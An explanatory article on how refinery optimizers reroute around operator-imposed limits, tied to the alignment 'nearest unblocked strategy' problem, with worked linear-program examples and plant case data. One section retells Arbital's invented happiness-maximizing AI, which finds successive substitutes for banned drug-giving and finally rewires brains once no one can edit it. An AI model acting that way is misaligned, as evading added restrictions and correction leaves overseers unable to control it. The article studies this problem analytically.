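# Optimizers that route around added constraints, in industrial plants and in AI agents

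## Plant optimizers, operator limits and the nearest unblocked strategy

Oil refineries and chemical plants commonly run under software that recalculates the most profitable way to operate every minute or so, then moves the plant towards it. Suppose an operator limits one flow, such as the steam that heats a distillation column. The software recalculates with the new limit and changes other flows, including some the operator may not have been thinking about. For instance, it may reduce the feed to the column, because a column with less heat can purify less material.

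Software of this kind is an optimizer, a process that searches for the option that scores highest on some objective. A trained AI model can also act as an optimizer, with a training reward in place of profit. If someone forbids one behaviour, an optimizer tends to settle on the closest behaviour that the ban does not cover. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

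### How a plant is run

Control of a large plant has layers that differ mainly in how often they act. *Optimal Operation with Changing Active Constraint Regions using Classical Advanced Control* (Reyes-Lúa, Zotică and Skogestad, 2018) places regulatory control, which works in seconds, at the bottom. A basic loop in this layer holds one measurement at a target, called a set point, by moving one valve, much as a thermostat does with a boiler. Supervisory control, the next layer up, works in minutes and supplies the set points. The layers above it are local optimization (hourly), site-wide optimization (daily) and scheduling (over weeks).

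In refineries the supervisory layer is often model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the process to predict where the plant is heading. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) describes the cycle. The software reads the current measurements and corrects its predictions. An economic optimizer then calculates the best steady state the plant can reach within its limits, and the controller plans a series of moves towards it. The controller makes only the first move, by sending new set points to the basic loops, and then starts again with fresh measurements. In refineries the economic step is usually a linear program (an optimization whose objective and constraints are all linear). It can repeat every minute, so a new limit takes effect almost at once.

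A plant's controller directly adjusts manipulated variables (MVs), such as a fuel flow or a valve's set point, to keep certain measured results within limits. These results, such as a temperature or a product purity, are called controlled variables (CVs). Many CVs have no target, only a low and a high limit, and the optimizer can search between those limits for more profitable operating conditions. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) describes a large controller, with 64 CVs and 44 inputs, on the catalytic cracking unit at the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, Canada.

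The objective is usually profit, which Elnawawi writes as:

Profit = Σ (product flow × product value) − Σ (feed flow × feed cost) − Σ (utility use × utility cost)

Steam and fuel count as utilities. If the staff care about something that has no price in this sum, such as pump wear, they have to add it as a constraint, a condition that every option must satisfy whatever its score.

A cooler gives a simple example of this rerouting. In a case that Reyes-Lúa and colleagues simulate, cooling water brings a hot stream down to a set temperature. The operators want as much hot flow as possible, but holding the temperature takes priority. When the cooling water warms up, the controller opens the water valve further. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can hold the temperature only by cutting the hot flow. The simulated system uses ordinary control loops and a priority rule rather than an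 optimizer, and the limit it reaches is the valve's physical range, not one an operator added. But if an operator capped the water flow below that limit, the controller would cut throughput in the same way, only sooner.

On a large unit, reaching one limit can set off a chain of effects. At around three in the morning on 30 January 2020, the product rate at Parkland dropped, and Elnawawi traced the cause through the plant data. Light hydrocarbons had reached their upper limit in the bottom stream of the de-ethanizer, a column that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The controller raised the steam to the column's reboiler to drive them out at the top. The extra vapour increased the pressure drop across the column until it also reached its limit, and the controller then cut the feed. A purity limit started this chain, not a new restriction from an operator. Still, someone watching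 only the product rate, which 36 variables directly affect, would not have seen why it fell.

### Why operators change the limits

Most plants let operators change the limits on manipulated and controlled variables (MVs and CVs) while the controller is running. A few sites lock some of the limits instead. Control consultant Boder compares the two approaches in *Switching off*, an article in *The Chemical Engineer*. Locking stops operators from crippling the controller, but Boder thinks it may also discourage good operators from thinking about which constraints matter.

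An operator clamps a variable by setting its low and high limits so close together that the optimizer can hardly move it. The reason is often local and temporary, such as a faulty instrument or a disturbance in the unit. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and Elnawawi points out that people may have forgotten the clamp by then. Each clamp removes a degree of freedom, and the controller compensates with moves nobody wanted, such as a change in feed rate. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) uses 48 hours of data from a refinery column to compare the limits in force with those in the design documents. At the operating point it describes in detail, three tightened limits were constraining the optimum. The operator restored one of them after 12 hours, and the paper concludes that the other two needed a closer look.

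Staff also clamp variables to steer an optimizer whose behaviour they dislike. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) gives three causes. Staff may not understand the objective or may find the solution counter-intuitive, engineers may have set the economic costs wrongly, or model errors may lead the optimizer to trade one limit against another incorrectly. A clamp added for any of these reasons is a patch, meaning a constraint or penalty that somebody adds to stop an unwanted behaviour after seeing it. If the cost or the model is wrong, the patch does not correct it, and the optimizer uses the same wrong number in its next recalculation.

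### The definition from alignment

The alignment idea comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a now-closed website that explained topics in mathematics and AI alignment. Let U be the objective and X the option that scores highest on it. The designers find X undesirable, so they add a penalty P that they believe covers everything bad about X. The optimizer then searches under U and P together, and its new optimum, X′, may be the option most similar to X that does not trigger P.

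The replacement tends to be similar to X because close relatives of X mostly share the feature that made it score well. If P picks out a different feature, an option can lose that feature and keep nearly all of the score. The ban removes the top-ranked option, and the one just below it becomes first. An earlier wording of the article, preserved on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the system has no hidden wish for the forbidden thing, and applies the idea to outright prohibitions as well as penalties.

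Arbital illustrates this with an invented AI whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish. With more computing power, it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 units for that. It then tries, in turn, giving people cocaine, researching a drug that isn't on any list, building a separate machine to administer the heroin, paying humans to administer it, and running an advertising campaign. The programmers patch each of these, and the AI goes back to taking out rubbish. Later, once it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

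In this story, each patch returns the AI to acceptable behaviour until the AI grows more capable and new options come within reach. A plant controller, by contrast, has a fixed set of valves and reroutes at the next recalculation. Its new optimum serves the same objective but, unlike the AI's substitute, need not look much like the old one. Siang and O'Connor warn that, because of the way linear programs work, even a minor shift in limits can change which constraints are active and with them the whole control strategy.

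### When to expect the problem

Arbital does not predict that every ban will fail. The article states three preconditions:

1. The system is running a search that can arrive at substitutes. If it picked X because X leads to some goal, then blocking X leaves it free to find another route to that goal.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours of X.
3. The designers have no exact statement of what they want in that domain.

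The conditions do not hold in tic-tac-toe. Suppose a program has a rule against playing in the centre. The board has nine squares, so a person can check every one and confirm that no other square offers the same strategic advantage. The program may well be searching, but there is no unlisted substitute for it to find, and the rules define exactly what counts as a win.

Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches, because its designers can state precisely which final positions are wins. The article also describes an imaginary early program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the designers forbid that, the program may well move its queen to the left edge instead, because they haven't removed the underlying cause.

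Most of what people want from a general-purpose AI is unlike chess in this respect. The word "poisonous", for example, covers a set of molecules whose boundary is too complicated to define with a handful of labelled examples. For the same reason, Arbital favors systems that choose among approved strategies over systems that may use any strategy not on a list of bad ones.

A refinery falls somewhere in between. Its controller certainly searches, but it has few enough manipulated variables (MVs) to list on a page, and its behavior is fairly regular. On an industrial controller with 30 MVs and 63 controlled variables (CVs), Siang and O'Connor worked out which limit each MV was being used to hold at every minute of a 200-day period. Three entries per MV covered more than 99% of what they found. But that record covers ordinary operation, and it has a long tail of rare combinations that an unusual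 clamp could push the controller into. The plant's objective is also less exact than it first appears. The profit formula is precise, but it leaves out some of what the operators want, since otherwise they would have no reason to clamp anything.

Since the 1970s, refineries have been running something close to a system that maximizes one quantity, profit, while an ad hoc penalty rules out some bad solutions. This makes them a good place to see what such a design does. In the comments under the article, one reader objected that nobody sensible would build a system to "maximize X" this way, because the design looked doomed for many other reasons as well. That may be right as a prediction about advanced AI, and people also dispute whether a trained model is that kind of system at all.

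### Constraints, penalties and the thing to protect

A hard constraint removes options, and no score can buy them back. A penalty leaves every option open and takes something off the score of some. Plants use both. Limits on MVs are typically hard, according to Seborg and colleagues, and for many of them the reason is physical: a valve cannot open further than fully open. Limits on CVs are usually soft, because after a large disturbance there may be no solution that respects every one of them. The software then allows a predicted measurement y to stray past its limits by an amount s,

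y_min − s ≤ y ≤ y_max + s,

and charges for it by adding a term that grows with the square of s to the cost it is minimizing. On the column that Vargan and colleagues studied, soft limits sit inside the hard ones as a buffer, and the CVs have no hard upper limits at all.

The programmers in the drug story chose a penalty. If giving someone heroin scored 150 units more than any alternative, a penalty of 100 would not prevent it. An optimizer can get past a penalty by accepting it or by choosing an action it doesn't cover. A hard constraint removes only the first option. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* also distinguishes between maximizing a reward subject to constraints and modifying the reward itself, but treats the two as similar for this problem.

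An optimizer can get around a limit because the limited variable is often not the quantity of concern, meaning the one somebody wanted to protect. For example, a controller normally uses steam to the bottom of a column to hold the purity of the bottom product. Siang and O'Connor note that if it starts using the steam to hold the pressure drop across the column instead, the column could be flooding, which means that liquid is backing up inside it. An operator worried about flooding might clamp the steam, but the optimizer could still raise other flows that load the column. A limit on the pressure drop would track flooding more closely, and Boder lists such limits among those a controller commonly has.

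Even a well-chosen controlled variable can stop matching the quantity that matters. Parkland's de-ethanizer controller uses a purity estimate based on temperature and pressure, with a correction from a gas analyser. When the analyser goes offline, an operator has to remove the correction by hand. If nobody does, Elnawawi explains, the controller keeps the estimate within its limits, and may move other parts of the plant to do so, even though the actual purity is different. An engineer who discovers this can fix the reading, but the programmers in the drug story had no measure of what they cared about, so they penalized one method after another.

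## A controller that re-solves around one clamped variable

After an operator clamps one variable in a refinery, a linear program (LP) determines how the rest of the plant responds, using fairly simple arithmetic. The LP is the first of the two stages of the refinery's model predictive control (MPC).

### Choosing targets and moving towards them

The LP sets a target for every manipulated variable (MV) and controlled variable (CV), and the second stage plans the moves that take the plant there. Because the LP starts from the model's prediction of where each variable is heading, it can run again and set new targets before the plant settles. Cutler, Golden and Johnston (2014) note in *How to connect real-time optimization to a predictive multivariable controller* that a complex process usually takes a number of hours to reach a steady state. A new clamp therefore changes the targets almost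 at once, but the operator may not see its full effect until much later.

The second stage adjusts the MVs to bring the predictions closer to the targets, but a setting called move suppression restrains how far it shifts each MV at a time. Elnawawi explains that without this setting, the calculated moves could be too aggressive for the plant and cause stability and safety problems. In most controllers, the planned moves must also end at the LP's targets, according to Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou in *MPC* (2009). So the second stage affects how quickly the plant reaches a new operating point, but has little effect on which point that is.

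According to *Shadow operator* (2023), a paper about training the staff of air separation plants, the first stage improves the economics only if some freedom remains once all the CVs are within their limits. If the controller has too few free variables to keep every CV within its limits, the first stage protects the most important ones, such as product purity. Clamps reduce the freedom left for improving the economics.

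### The linear program and its corners

Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, write the LP in terms of changes from the plant's present state. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

minimize Σᵢ cᵢ ΔMVᵢ

subject to

ΔCVⱼ = Σᵢ kᵢⱼ ΔMVᵢ

ΔCVⱼ,min ≤ ΔCVⱼ ≤ ΔCVⱼ,max

ΔMVᵢ,min ≤ ΔMVᵢ ≤ ΔMVᵢ,max

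Here cᵢ is the cost of MV i, the profit the plant loses when that variable rises by one unit. It is negative if raising the variable makes money. The gain kᵢⱼ is how far CV j eventually moves if MV i rises by one unit and the other MVs stay where they are. An operator who clamps a variable changes only the limits in the last two lines.

With two MVs, the problem can be drawn as a graph with one MV on each axis. Each limit is a straight line with an allowed side, and the points that satisfy all the limits form a polygon. Points that earn equal profit also lie on a straight line, and the lines for higher profits run parallel to it. As such a line moves across the polygon in the direction of rising profit, the last place it touches is a corner, or a whole edge if the line is parallel to that edge. In that case, the corners at either end are as profitable as any point between them. A point inside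 the polygon can't be the best, because a small move towards higher profit would still satisfy all the limits.

The same holds with more variables. At a corner, the number of limits that hold exactly equals the number of MVs. Engineers often use an equivalent rule, quoted by Elnawawi and colleagues, that the number of MVs floating between their limits equals the number of CVs at theirs. If an operator clamps a floating MV, either a CV has to leave its limit or another MV has to leave its own limit and start floating. Industrial controllers typically have more CVs than MVs, as Siang and O'Connor point out, so the LP has many possible corners to move between.

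### What one new limit can do

Elnawawi and colleagues illustrate the effect of a clamp with a plant of two MVs and two CVs. The polygon has four corners, and the most profitable is where a limit on the first CV meets a limit on the second. They then add a third CV. While its limit is loose, its line lies outside the polygon and has no effect. Clamping the third CV moves the line inwards, which cuts off the most profitable corner.

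The cut creates two new corners, and the LP solution moves to the one where limits on the second and third CVs meet. The first CV now floats between its limits. Profit is lower because the clamp removed the best option. The clamp also reverses the direction in which the first MV must move from its present value to reach the optimum, even though the operator only tightened a limit on a CV. According to the paper, such a reversal in a real plant could mean a cut in feed or higher steam use.

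How far the MVs move depends on the gains. In one example from *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (O'Connor, Lim and Elnawawi, 2022), lowering a CV's high limit from 1.2 to 1.0 shifts the first MV's planned move from −10 to +10 and the second's from +10 to almost zero. Changes this large occur when two MVs affect two CVs in nearly the same proportions.

A gain matrix from the same slides shows why. Raising the first MV by one unit raises the two CVs by 1 and 3, and raising the second by one unit raises them by 2 and 6.1, so the second MV has almost exactly twice the effect of the first. To lower the second CV by 0.2 without changing the first, the controller has to raise the first MV by 4 and lower the second by 2, and the effects of these moves nearly cancel out. If the last gain were 6.6 instead of 6.1, moves of about 0.67 and 0.33 would be enough.

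A tighter limit can also leave the LP with no solution. Cutler and colleagues simulated a depropanizer, a column that separates propane from heavier material, with four variables already held at targets from a separate optimizer. They lowered the high limit on the pressure drop across the column from 3.62 to 3.55 psi, about 2%, after which no solution satisfied every constraint. The usual response is to drop the lowest-ranked constraints until a solution exists. After they dropped two, the LP raised the feed to its upper limit, 2,500 barrels a day above its target, and moved the temperature at the bottom of the column about 4°F below its own limit.

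The changes may be much milder on a real unit. Vargan and colleagues concluded from their refinery column that when operators tighten limits carefully, the structure of the best solution rarely changes very much. For instance, one limit was set at 368 instead of the design value of 369. They estimated the effect of each tightened limit twice, first from the slope of the objective at the current optimum and then by solving again with the design value restored. Both methods ranked the limits in the same order of importance throughout the 48 hours of data. The slope would have been a poor guide if tightening a limit had often moved the plant to a very different corner.

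So a small clamp usually produces a small, orderly response. Unfortunately, an orderly response can still defeat the purpose of the clamp.

### Two heaters and a shared stack

The plant in this example is imaginary, constructed here to keep the arithmetic short. Two heaters, a and b, can each supply up to 10 units of heat. Each unit of feed, F, needs one unit of heat, and the plant can take at most 15 units of feed. The constraints are therefore F ≤ a + b and F ≤ 15, along with the two heater limits. The optimizer maximizes

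Profit = 4F − a − 1.5b

Both heaters discharge into one stack. The operator is worried about the load on it,

L = a + 1.25b

but the controller has no model of L and no limit on it.

A unit of feed earns 4 and heating it costs at most 1.5, so the optimizer takes all the feed it can. It runs the cheaper heater at full capacity and gets the rest of the heat from the other. That gives a = 10 and b = 5, with a profit of 42.5 and a stack load of 16.25. Three limits hold exactly (a = 10, F = 15 and F = a + b), one for each variable the optimizer can move.

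To lower the load, the operator clamps heater a at 7, since a accounts for 10 of the 16.25 units. But heater b has spare capacity and the feed is still worth far more than the heat, so the optimizer raises b to 8 and keeps the feed at 15. Profit falls to 41, and the load rises to 17.

The operator sees this and also limits b to 4. There is no third heater, so the controller has to cut the feed to 11. The load falls to 12 and the profit to 31.

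Suppose an engineer had instead added L to the controller as a CV with a high limit of 12. Feed heated by a earns 3 per unit of load, while feed heated by b earns 2, so the optimizer keeps a at 10 and cuts b to 1.6. The load is 12, the same as with two clamps, but the profit is 34.

| Added limits | a | b | Feed | Profit | Stack load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 15 | 42.5 | 16.25 |
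| a ≤ 7 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 41 | 17 |
| a ≤ 7 and b ≤ 4 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 31 | 12 |
| a = 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 12.5 |
| L ≤ 12 | 10 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 34 | 12 |

The operator's first plan would have failed even with a tighter clamp on a, because no clamp on a alone can bring the load down to 12. As a comes down to 5, b climbs to 10 and the load reaches 17.5. The feed starts to fall only when a drops below 5. The load returns to its original 16.25 when a reaches 3.75, and is still 12.5 with heater a shut off completely.

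### The displacement rule

The rise in load is easy to derive. Let d be the amount of the original activity that the clamp removes, and s the amount of the substitute that the optimizer adds. If the two do h₁ and h₂ units of harm per unit of activity, then

change in harm = s·h₂ − d·h₁

When the substitute makes up the whole shortfall one for one, s equals d, and this becomes

change in harm = d × (h₂ − h₁)

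The change in harm equals the amount displaced times the difference in harm per unit between the substitute and the original. In the heater plant, that is 3 × (1.25 − 1) = 0.75, so harm rises from 16.25 to 17.

The clamp on heater a reduced profit by 3 × (1.5 − 1) = 1.5, or 0.5 for every unit taken from the heater. Economists and engineers call that rate a shadow price, which Elnawawi defines as the change in the best achievable objective per unit change in a limit. The limit on b removed 4 units of heat and reduced profit by 10, or 2.5 per unit. This rate was higher because the plant lost the feed as well. When a clamp removes a lot of activity but barely reduces profit, something else has probably replaced that activity.

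The optimizer chose heater b based only on the difference in cost, because stack load doesn't appear in the LP. If b had added only 0.8 to the load for each unit of heat, the same clamp and substitution would have lowered the load by 0.6. An operator can't predict whether a clamp will raise or lower the load without knowing what the substitute will be and how much load it adds per unit of heat.

On a larger unit, several variables may compensate at once, and an engineer needs the gain matrix to add up the effects. Peterson, Punuru and colleagues (2011), in the patent *Model predictive controller solution analysis process*, describe how to do this. They sort the gains into four blocks:

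- A: the effect of the free MVs on the CVs that are at their limits
- B: the effect of the MVs at their limits on those same CVs
- C: the effect of the free MVs on the CVs that are floating
- D: the effect of the MVs at their limits on the floating CVs

If someone moves the limit on a clamped MV, and the controller goes on holding the same CVs at their limits, the effect per unit on the floating CVs is

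D − C A⁻¹ B

The first term is the direct effect of the clamped variable. The second is the effect of everything the controller does to compensate.

In the heater plant, the free MV is b, and the controller holds the balance between heat and feed at its limit. One unit from either heater counts equally towards that balance, so A and B are both 1. The controller doesn't track the stack load, but an engineer can include it in the calculation with D = 1 and C = 1.25. The total is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. Taking one unit off heater a would therefore reduce the load by one unit if b stayed still, but increases it by a quarter of a unit when the optimizer is running.

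Elnawawi and colleagues warn that gains can change sign in this way once the calculation includes the active limits. An operator adjusting one heater at a time in manual control would correctly find the original gain of 1, but that gain doesn't describe the plant when an optimizer is adjusting the other heater.

The result applies only until the plant reaches another limit. To find that point, Peterson and colleagues compare how much room each unconstrained variable has left with how fast it moves as the clamp tightens. Heater b has 5 units of room and rises by one unit for each unit the operator takes off a, so the operator can lower a by 5 before b reaches its limit. After that, each further unit off a reduces the load by a full unit.

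### When a single clamp works

A clamp works without complications if it limits the quantity the operator is worried about. If that had been overheated tubes inside heater a, holding the heater at 7 would have been enough, whatever b did afterwards.

Otherwise, the result depends on the substitute. The clamp still helps if the substitute is less harmful than what it replaces, and it helps more if no substitute is worth using. If heat from b cost more than 4 per unit, the full value of the feed, the optimizer would never use it. The plant would start with a = 10 and a load of 10, and clamping a at 7 would reduce the load to 7.

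Even with the original prices, one clamp could have worked if the operator had put it on heater b. Heater a is already at full capacity, so it cannot make up for a cut in b. Limiting b to 1.6 gives a load of 12 and a profit of 34, the same as limiting the load itself.

But that clamp depends on the capacity of heater a, which has nothing to do with the stack. If a repair later raises that capacity from 10 to 12 and b is still clamped at 1.6, the optimizer runs a at 12, takes in 13.6 units of feed and pushes the load up to 14. With a limit on L, it would run a at 12, turn b off and keep the load at 12. To choose b, the operator also needs to know how much each heater adds to the load and which of them has capacity to spare. Someone who knows that can probably write down the limit on L.

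### Evidence from working plants

The evidence that clamps cause unwanted compensation comes mainly from engineering practice, not from incident reports. People at the Parkland refinery in Burnaby told Elnawawi that incorrect clamps were a common problem in daily operation. Boder describes two operator complaints that fit the heater example. The controller may be missing an important constraint, and it may relieve a constraint by moving a combination of variables that operators dislike. Peterson and colleagues developed their method because an operator who changed a limit could not tell which constraint would become active next without running an offline simulation. None of these sources gives a measured case in which a clamp raised the quantity the operator was trying to lower.

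A clamp is hard to trace partly because it can affect variables that the clamped one doesn't directly influence. Elnawawi gives the example of an invented controller with three MVs and four CVs, in which one CV falls from its usual limit for no obvious reason. To find the cause, an engineer has to trace back from that CV to an MV that affects it, then to another CV, another MV, a third CV and finally an MV clamped at its low limit. The clamped MV has no direct effect on the CV that fell. An engineer with no knowledge of the process would have to check all seven variables, and the controller at Burnaby has more than a hundred.

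The closest thing to a documented case comes from the same refinery. On 11 September 2019, the target for the riser outlet temperature on the catalytic cracking unit dropped repeatedly over about 14 hours. The riser is the chamber where hot catalyst breaks the oil into lighter products, and its temperature determines how severe the cracking is. Elnawawi and colleagues traced the drops to the controller's response to a pressure problem.

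Pressure differences keep the catalyst circulating between the reactor and the regenerator, the vessel that prepares used catalyst for another pass. The pressure difference across the valve that feeds regenerated catalyst into the riser has to stay above a safe minimum, or hydrocarbons can flow backwards into the regenerator and possibly explode. During an upset that day, the measured difference across this valve was at its low limit, and the plant needed a larger one to keep the catalyst moving.

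The controller could raise it by adjusting three variables: the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, the riser outlet temperature and the feed rate. The pressure difference was already at its upper limit. The riser temperature was the next best choice under the costs engineers had set when designing the controller, so the controller lowered that temperature.

As in the heater plant, one variable reached its limit and the controller substituted the next cheapest. The paper doesn't attribute the limit to an operator's clamp, however, and the outcome was different because the quantity of concern, the pressure difference across the valve, was one of the controller's own CVs and had its own limit. The controller could therefore use another variable to protect it, although this made the riser cooler.

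## A refinery unit clamped until its optimizer was switched off

A controller can route around a clamp only if it has other variables left to move. Boder describes an oil refinery where operators had gradually taken away nearly all of those variables.

The refinery ran a large optimization scheme on its fluid catalytic cracker, the same type of unit as Parkland's. One optimizer directed separate controllers for the reactor, the regenerator and several distillation columns. The staff had switched the optimizer off and left it off for quite a while before the refinery called Boder in.

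Operators had caused the problem by gradually clamping most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could move. They had also clamped many of the controlled variables (CVs), which on such a unit might include product analyses, safety limits and the pressure differences that warn of flooding. Nearly every basic controller was at a limit, so the optimizer had no freedom left.

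This is one consultant's recollection, and Boder gives no date, count of the clamps or estimate of the lost profit. But Boder calls it the most common problem Boder has seen with controllers of this type, in petrochemical plants as well as refineries. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) also describes operators narrowing limits until a controller delivers little benefit, and reports that many control applications deliver only half their original value within three years. That figure covers every cause of decline, including model errors and faulty instruments, and the article leads into a second article about a software product for the problem.

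### How the limits pile up

This can happen without any operator doing anything foolish. Suppose a flow meter starts giving erratic readings. An operator narrows the limits on that flow to keep the controller from responding to a false signal, and the unit steadies. The controller now has one fewer variable to adjust, so it compensates with another, perhaps by lowering the feed rate. Someone on the next shift dislikes the lower feed rate and clamps that too. The second clamp is a response to the first, but the person who adds it may not know about the first.

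The average number of clamps in force is the rate at which operators add them multiplied by how long each one stays. If operators add one a week and remove it after two days, the unit usually has none. If they add them at the same rate but leave each one in place for six months, the unit has about 26.

Clamps stay in place partly because they are hard to find. An engineer troubleshooting Parkland's cracker controller may have to look through more than 400 trends, according to Elnawawi and colleagues.

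Loosening one clamp at a time to test its effect can also mislead. Suppose a column needs one unit of heat for each unit of feed, and operators have clamped both at 10. An operator who frees only the feed sees no gain, because there is no heat to process more. Freeing only the heat doesn't help either. Each clamp looks harmless when tested alone, even though together they limit production.

Operators may also have little reason to look. According to the Oil & Gas Journal article, they generally leave a control application running as long as it makes the plant run more smoothly and their work no harder. A clamp can help with both, and losing profit doesn't disrupt the plant or add to their work.

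A clamp may also provide a safety margin. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003), which draws on visits to more than five refineries, explains that advanced control pushes a plant into the furthest corners of its operating range. When one of the optimizer's assumptions fails there, conditions can deteriorate quickly, and the operator has to take over with little room for error. A clamp that holds the plant back from a corner could leave more room, but the profit formula doesn't include that benefit.

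### When operators dislike the controller's moves

Other clamps start when operators dislike the combination of variables the controller moves to relieve a constraint. Boder offers several possible explanations. The controller may lack a constraint that matters to the operators, either because the designers left it out or because a new bottleneck has appeared. Its priorities may need adjusting to reflect the operators' experience or new objectives. Or the controller may be right, in which case the operators need training.

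In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues give an example of a correct move that looks wrong. On a paper machine, steam at two pressures dries the paper, and operators want the moisture on target at two points, the size press and the reel. A disturbance pushes both off target. If each point has its own control loop, the first loop corrects the moisture at the size press, but the steam pressure in the second loop reaches its upper limit, so the moisture at the reel stays off target.

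A predictive controller instead lets the paper at the size press become drier than its target, which brings the moisture at the reel closer to its own target. An operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted. Clamping the first steam pressure would make the size press look right again but move the reel further from its target.

A clamp looks the same on the screen whether the operator has noticed a missing constraint or misunderstood a good move, so someone has to ask the operator which it was. If a constraint is missing, the controller needs a new limit or a different priority, but if the operator misunderstood, the clamp reduces performance with no benefit. Forbes and colleagues report that Saudi Aramco, the oil company where two of them worked, made clearly better use of its controllers at sites where operators had basic training and talked regularly with engineers.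 They base this on experience, not a measured comparison.

### When the rerouting stops

Boder illustrates the effect of clamping with a distillation column that has two main manipulated variables (MVs), the temperature at the top and the flow to the reboiler at the bottom. Their limits form a rectangle, and cutting each range to a quarter of its width leaves one sixteenth of the area. Each further variable multiplies the shrinkage, so halving the ranges of ten MVs leaves less than a thousandth of the original combinations, although no single limit has changed drastically.

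Profit doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to how much the clamps shrink the operating region. If the most profitable corner is still inside the limits, the optimizer can keep using it and the clamps cost nothing that day. But the best corner moves when the feed, the weather or prices change, and a smaller region is less likely to contain the new one.

If operators clamp every MV, the optimizer has only one operating point to choose from, so it can't reroute. Boder describes this as going back to a kind of "setpoint control", in which operators in effect choose each value themselves. They have to change by hand the values that the controller could have recalculated every minute, and Elnawawi and colleagues point out that a human operator finds it very difficult to hold a plant at five or ten limits at once. Operators usually keep a wider margin instead, which is steadier but less profitable.

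Enough clamps do stop an optimizer from finding substitutes, at least in a plant with a short list of variables. Nobody has to predict the substitutes, because the clamps remove every way of reaching them. But the optimizer then no longer does anything useful, so the operators lose almost nothing by switching it off. Before that point, the optimizer can lose some of its value and still be able to reroute, as it did after the first clamp in the two-heater example.

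### Two days of limits at Slovnaft

Boder's refinery had reached the end of this process. Vargan and colleagues studied a column that was still running normally, and their data show how far its limits had drifted. The column separates the products of a catalytic cracker at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. Its Honeywell controller handles 23 CVs, 11 MVs and 13 disturbances, which are measured influences that the controller can't change.

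The researchers call the design limits "ideal" and the operators' temporary limits "real". Most real limits are tighter than the ideal ones, but some are looser.

They ran a steady-state copy of the controller on hourly data from 15 and 16 February 2022. To measure the loss from each tightened limit, they restored that limit to its design value and calculated how much the objective improved.

At the hour they describe in detail, eight of the 58 limits in the model were restricting the solution. They set one aside because the variable had already strayed past its soft limit. Of the other seven, four were at their design values and operators had tightened three:

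| Upper limit on | In force | Design value | Loss per unit of tightening | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 20 | 368 | 369 | 9,999 | about 10,000 |
| CV 8 | 316 | 326 | 9,999 | about 100,000 |
| CV 1 | 191.5 | 195 | 93 | about 330 |

The paper reports gaps of 0.28% to 1.83% between the real and ideal limits, but its own values for CV 8 differ by about 3%. By either figure, operators had moved these limits only slightly.

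The losses are in units of the model's objective, which combines economic terms with penalties for straying past soft limits, so a loss of 100,000 doesn't mean that the refinery lost 100,000 euros. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers*, an earlier poster by Vargan, Puk and colleagues, lists a largest loss of about 90,000, for CV 8, which was roughly nine millionths of the whole objective. That fraction isn't a share of profit, because the objective includes the penalties, but nothing in the data suggests that clamps were severely limiting this column.

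Some of the limits set by design appear to have mattered more than the ones operators tightened. Relaxing any of three design limits by one unit would have improved the objective by at least 800,000, compared with at most 9,999 for any of the tightened limits. The comparison is rough because the variables have different units, but an engineer might have gained more from this column by questioning the design than by pursuing the operators' changes.

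The poster also shows that the limit on CV 1 caused a small loss for almost the entire two days. A limit on MV 11 caused a loss from noon on the first day until one in the morning, and again from one in the afternoon on the second day until the data ended. Some losses stop and start again within a day, so operators don't simply add clamps and forget them. Others, such as the one on CV 1, persist but are too small for anyone to notice.

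The method suits a column with a few tight limits better than a unit like Boder's. It restores one limit at a time, so it can miss cases where production would rise only if several limits were restored together, like those on the feed and the heat in the example above. On a unit where operators had clamped nearly everything, the analysis could show that restoring almost any single limit would gain little.

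### Who may change the limits

Boder sees two schools of thought on whether to lock a controller's limits. Some plants leave them open and give operators as much freedom as possible, including the power to drop any noncritical variable from the controller. Others lock the limits, letting operators turn the controller on or off but change only the limits they need to run the unit.

Free access keeps good operators thinking about constraints and lets them use knowledge the software lacks. In one incident that Krebsbach and Musliner studied, a faulty blower cut the air supply to a cracker by half, and the temperature in the riser fell. The control loop normally adds hot catalyst when the temperature drops, but with so little air, more catalyst would have cooled the riser further. The plant's official procedure was to give the loop an abnormally low temperature target so that it wouldn't add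 any. The loop was a basic controller, not an optimizer, but an operator who could only turn it on or off could not have done this.

Besides preventing harmful clamps, locking makes problems easier to see. If operators dislike what a locked controller is doing, they have to turn it off, and Boder argues that this forces engineers to address the problem properly. Operators with free access can instead clamp it and leave it running. The Oil & Gas Journal article lists the service factor, essentially the share of time a controller is switched on, among the measures plants most often use to decide whether one needs maintenance, but a controller with every variable clamped could still score 100%.

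But an on/off switch is a crude tool. Boder finds that when a problem occurs on a large controller, operators tend to switch off the whole thing instead of isolating the fault, so one bad instrument could leave the plant with no optimization. Switching off also returns control to the operator abruptly. Krebsbach and Musliner describe advanced control as all-or-nothing, because the operator takes no part in what it controls while it is on and has to run everything once it is off. Operators typically turn it off when something has gone wrong, which is a bad time to take over a plant that the optimizer has pushed up against its constraints.

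Some controllers offer a partial compromise. According to *Model predictive controller solution analysis process*, a single variable can have separate limits for the operator, the engineer and equipment safety. A site could let operators move their own limits freely inside the engineer's. That would stop them from opening a limit too far, but not from clamping the variable by setting its low and high limits too close together. To prevent clamping, the site would also need to require a minimum gap between the two limits.

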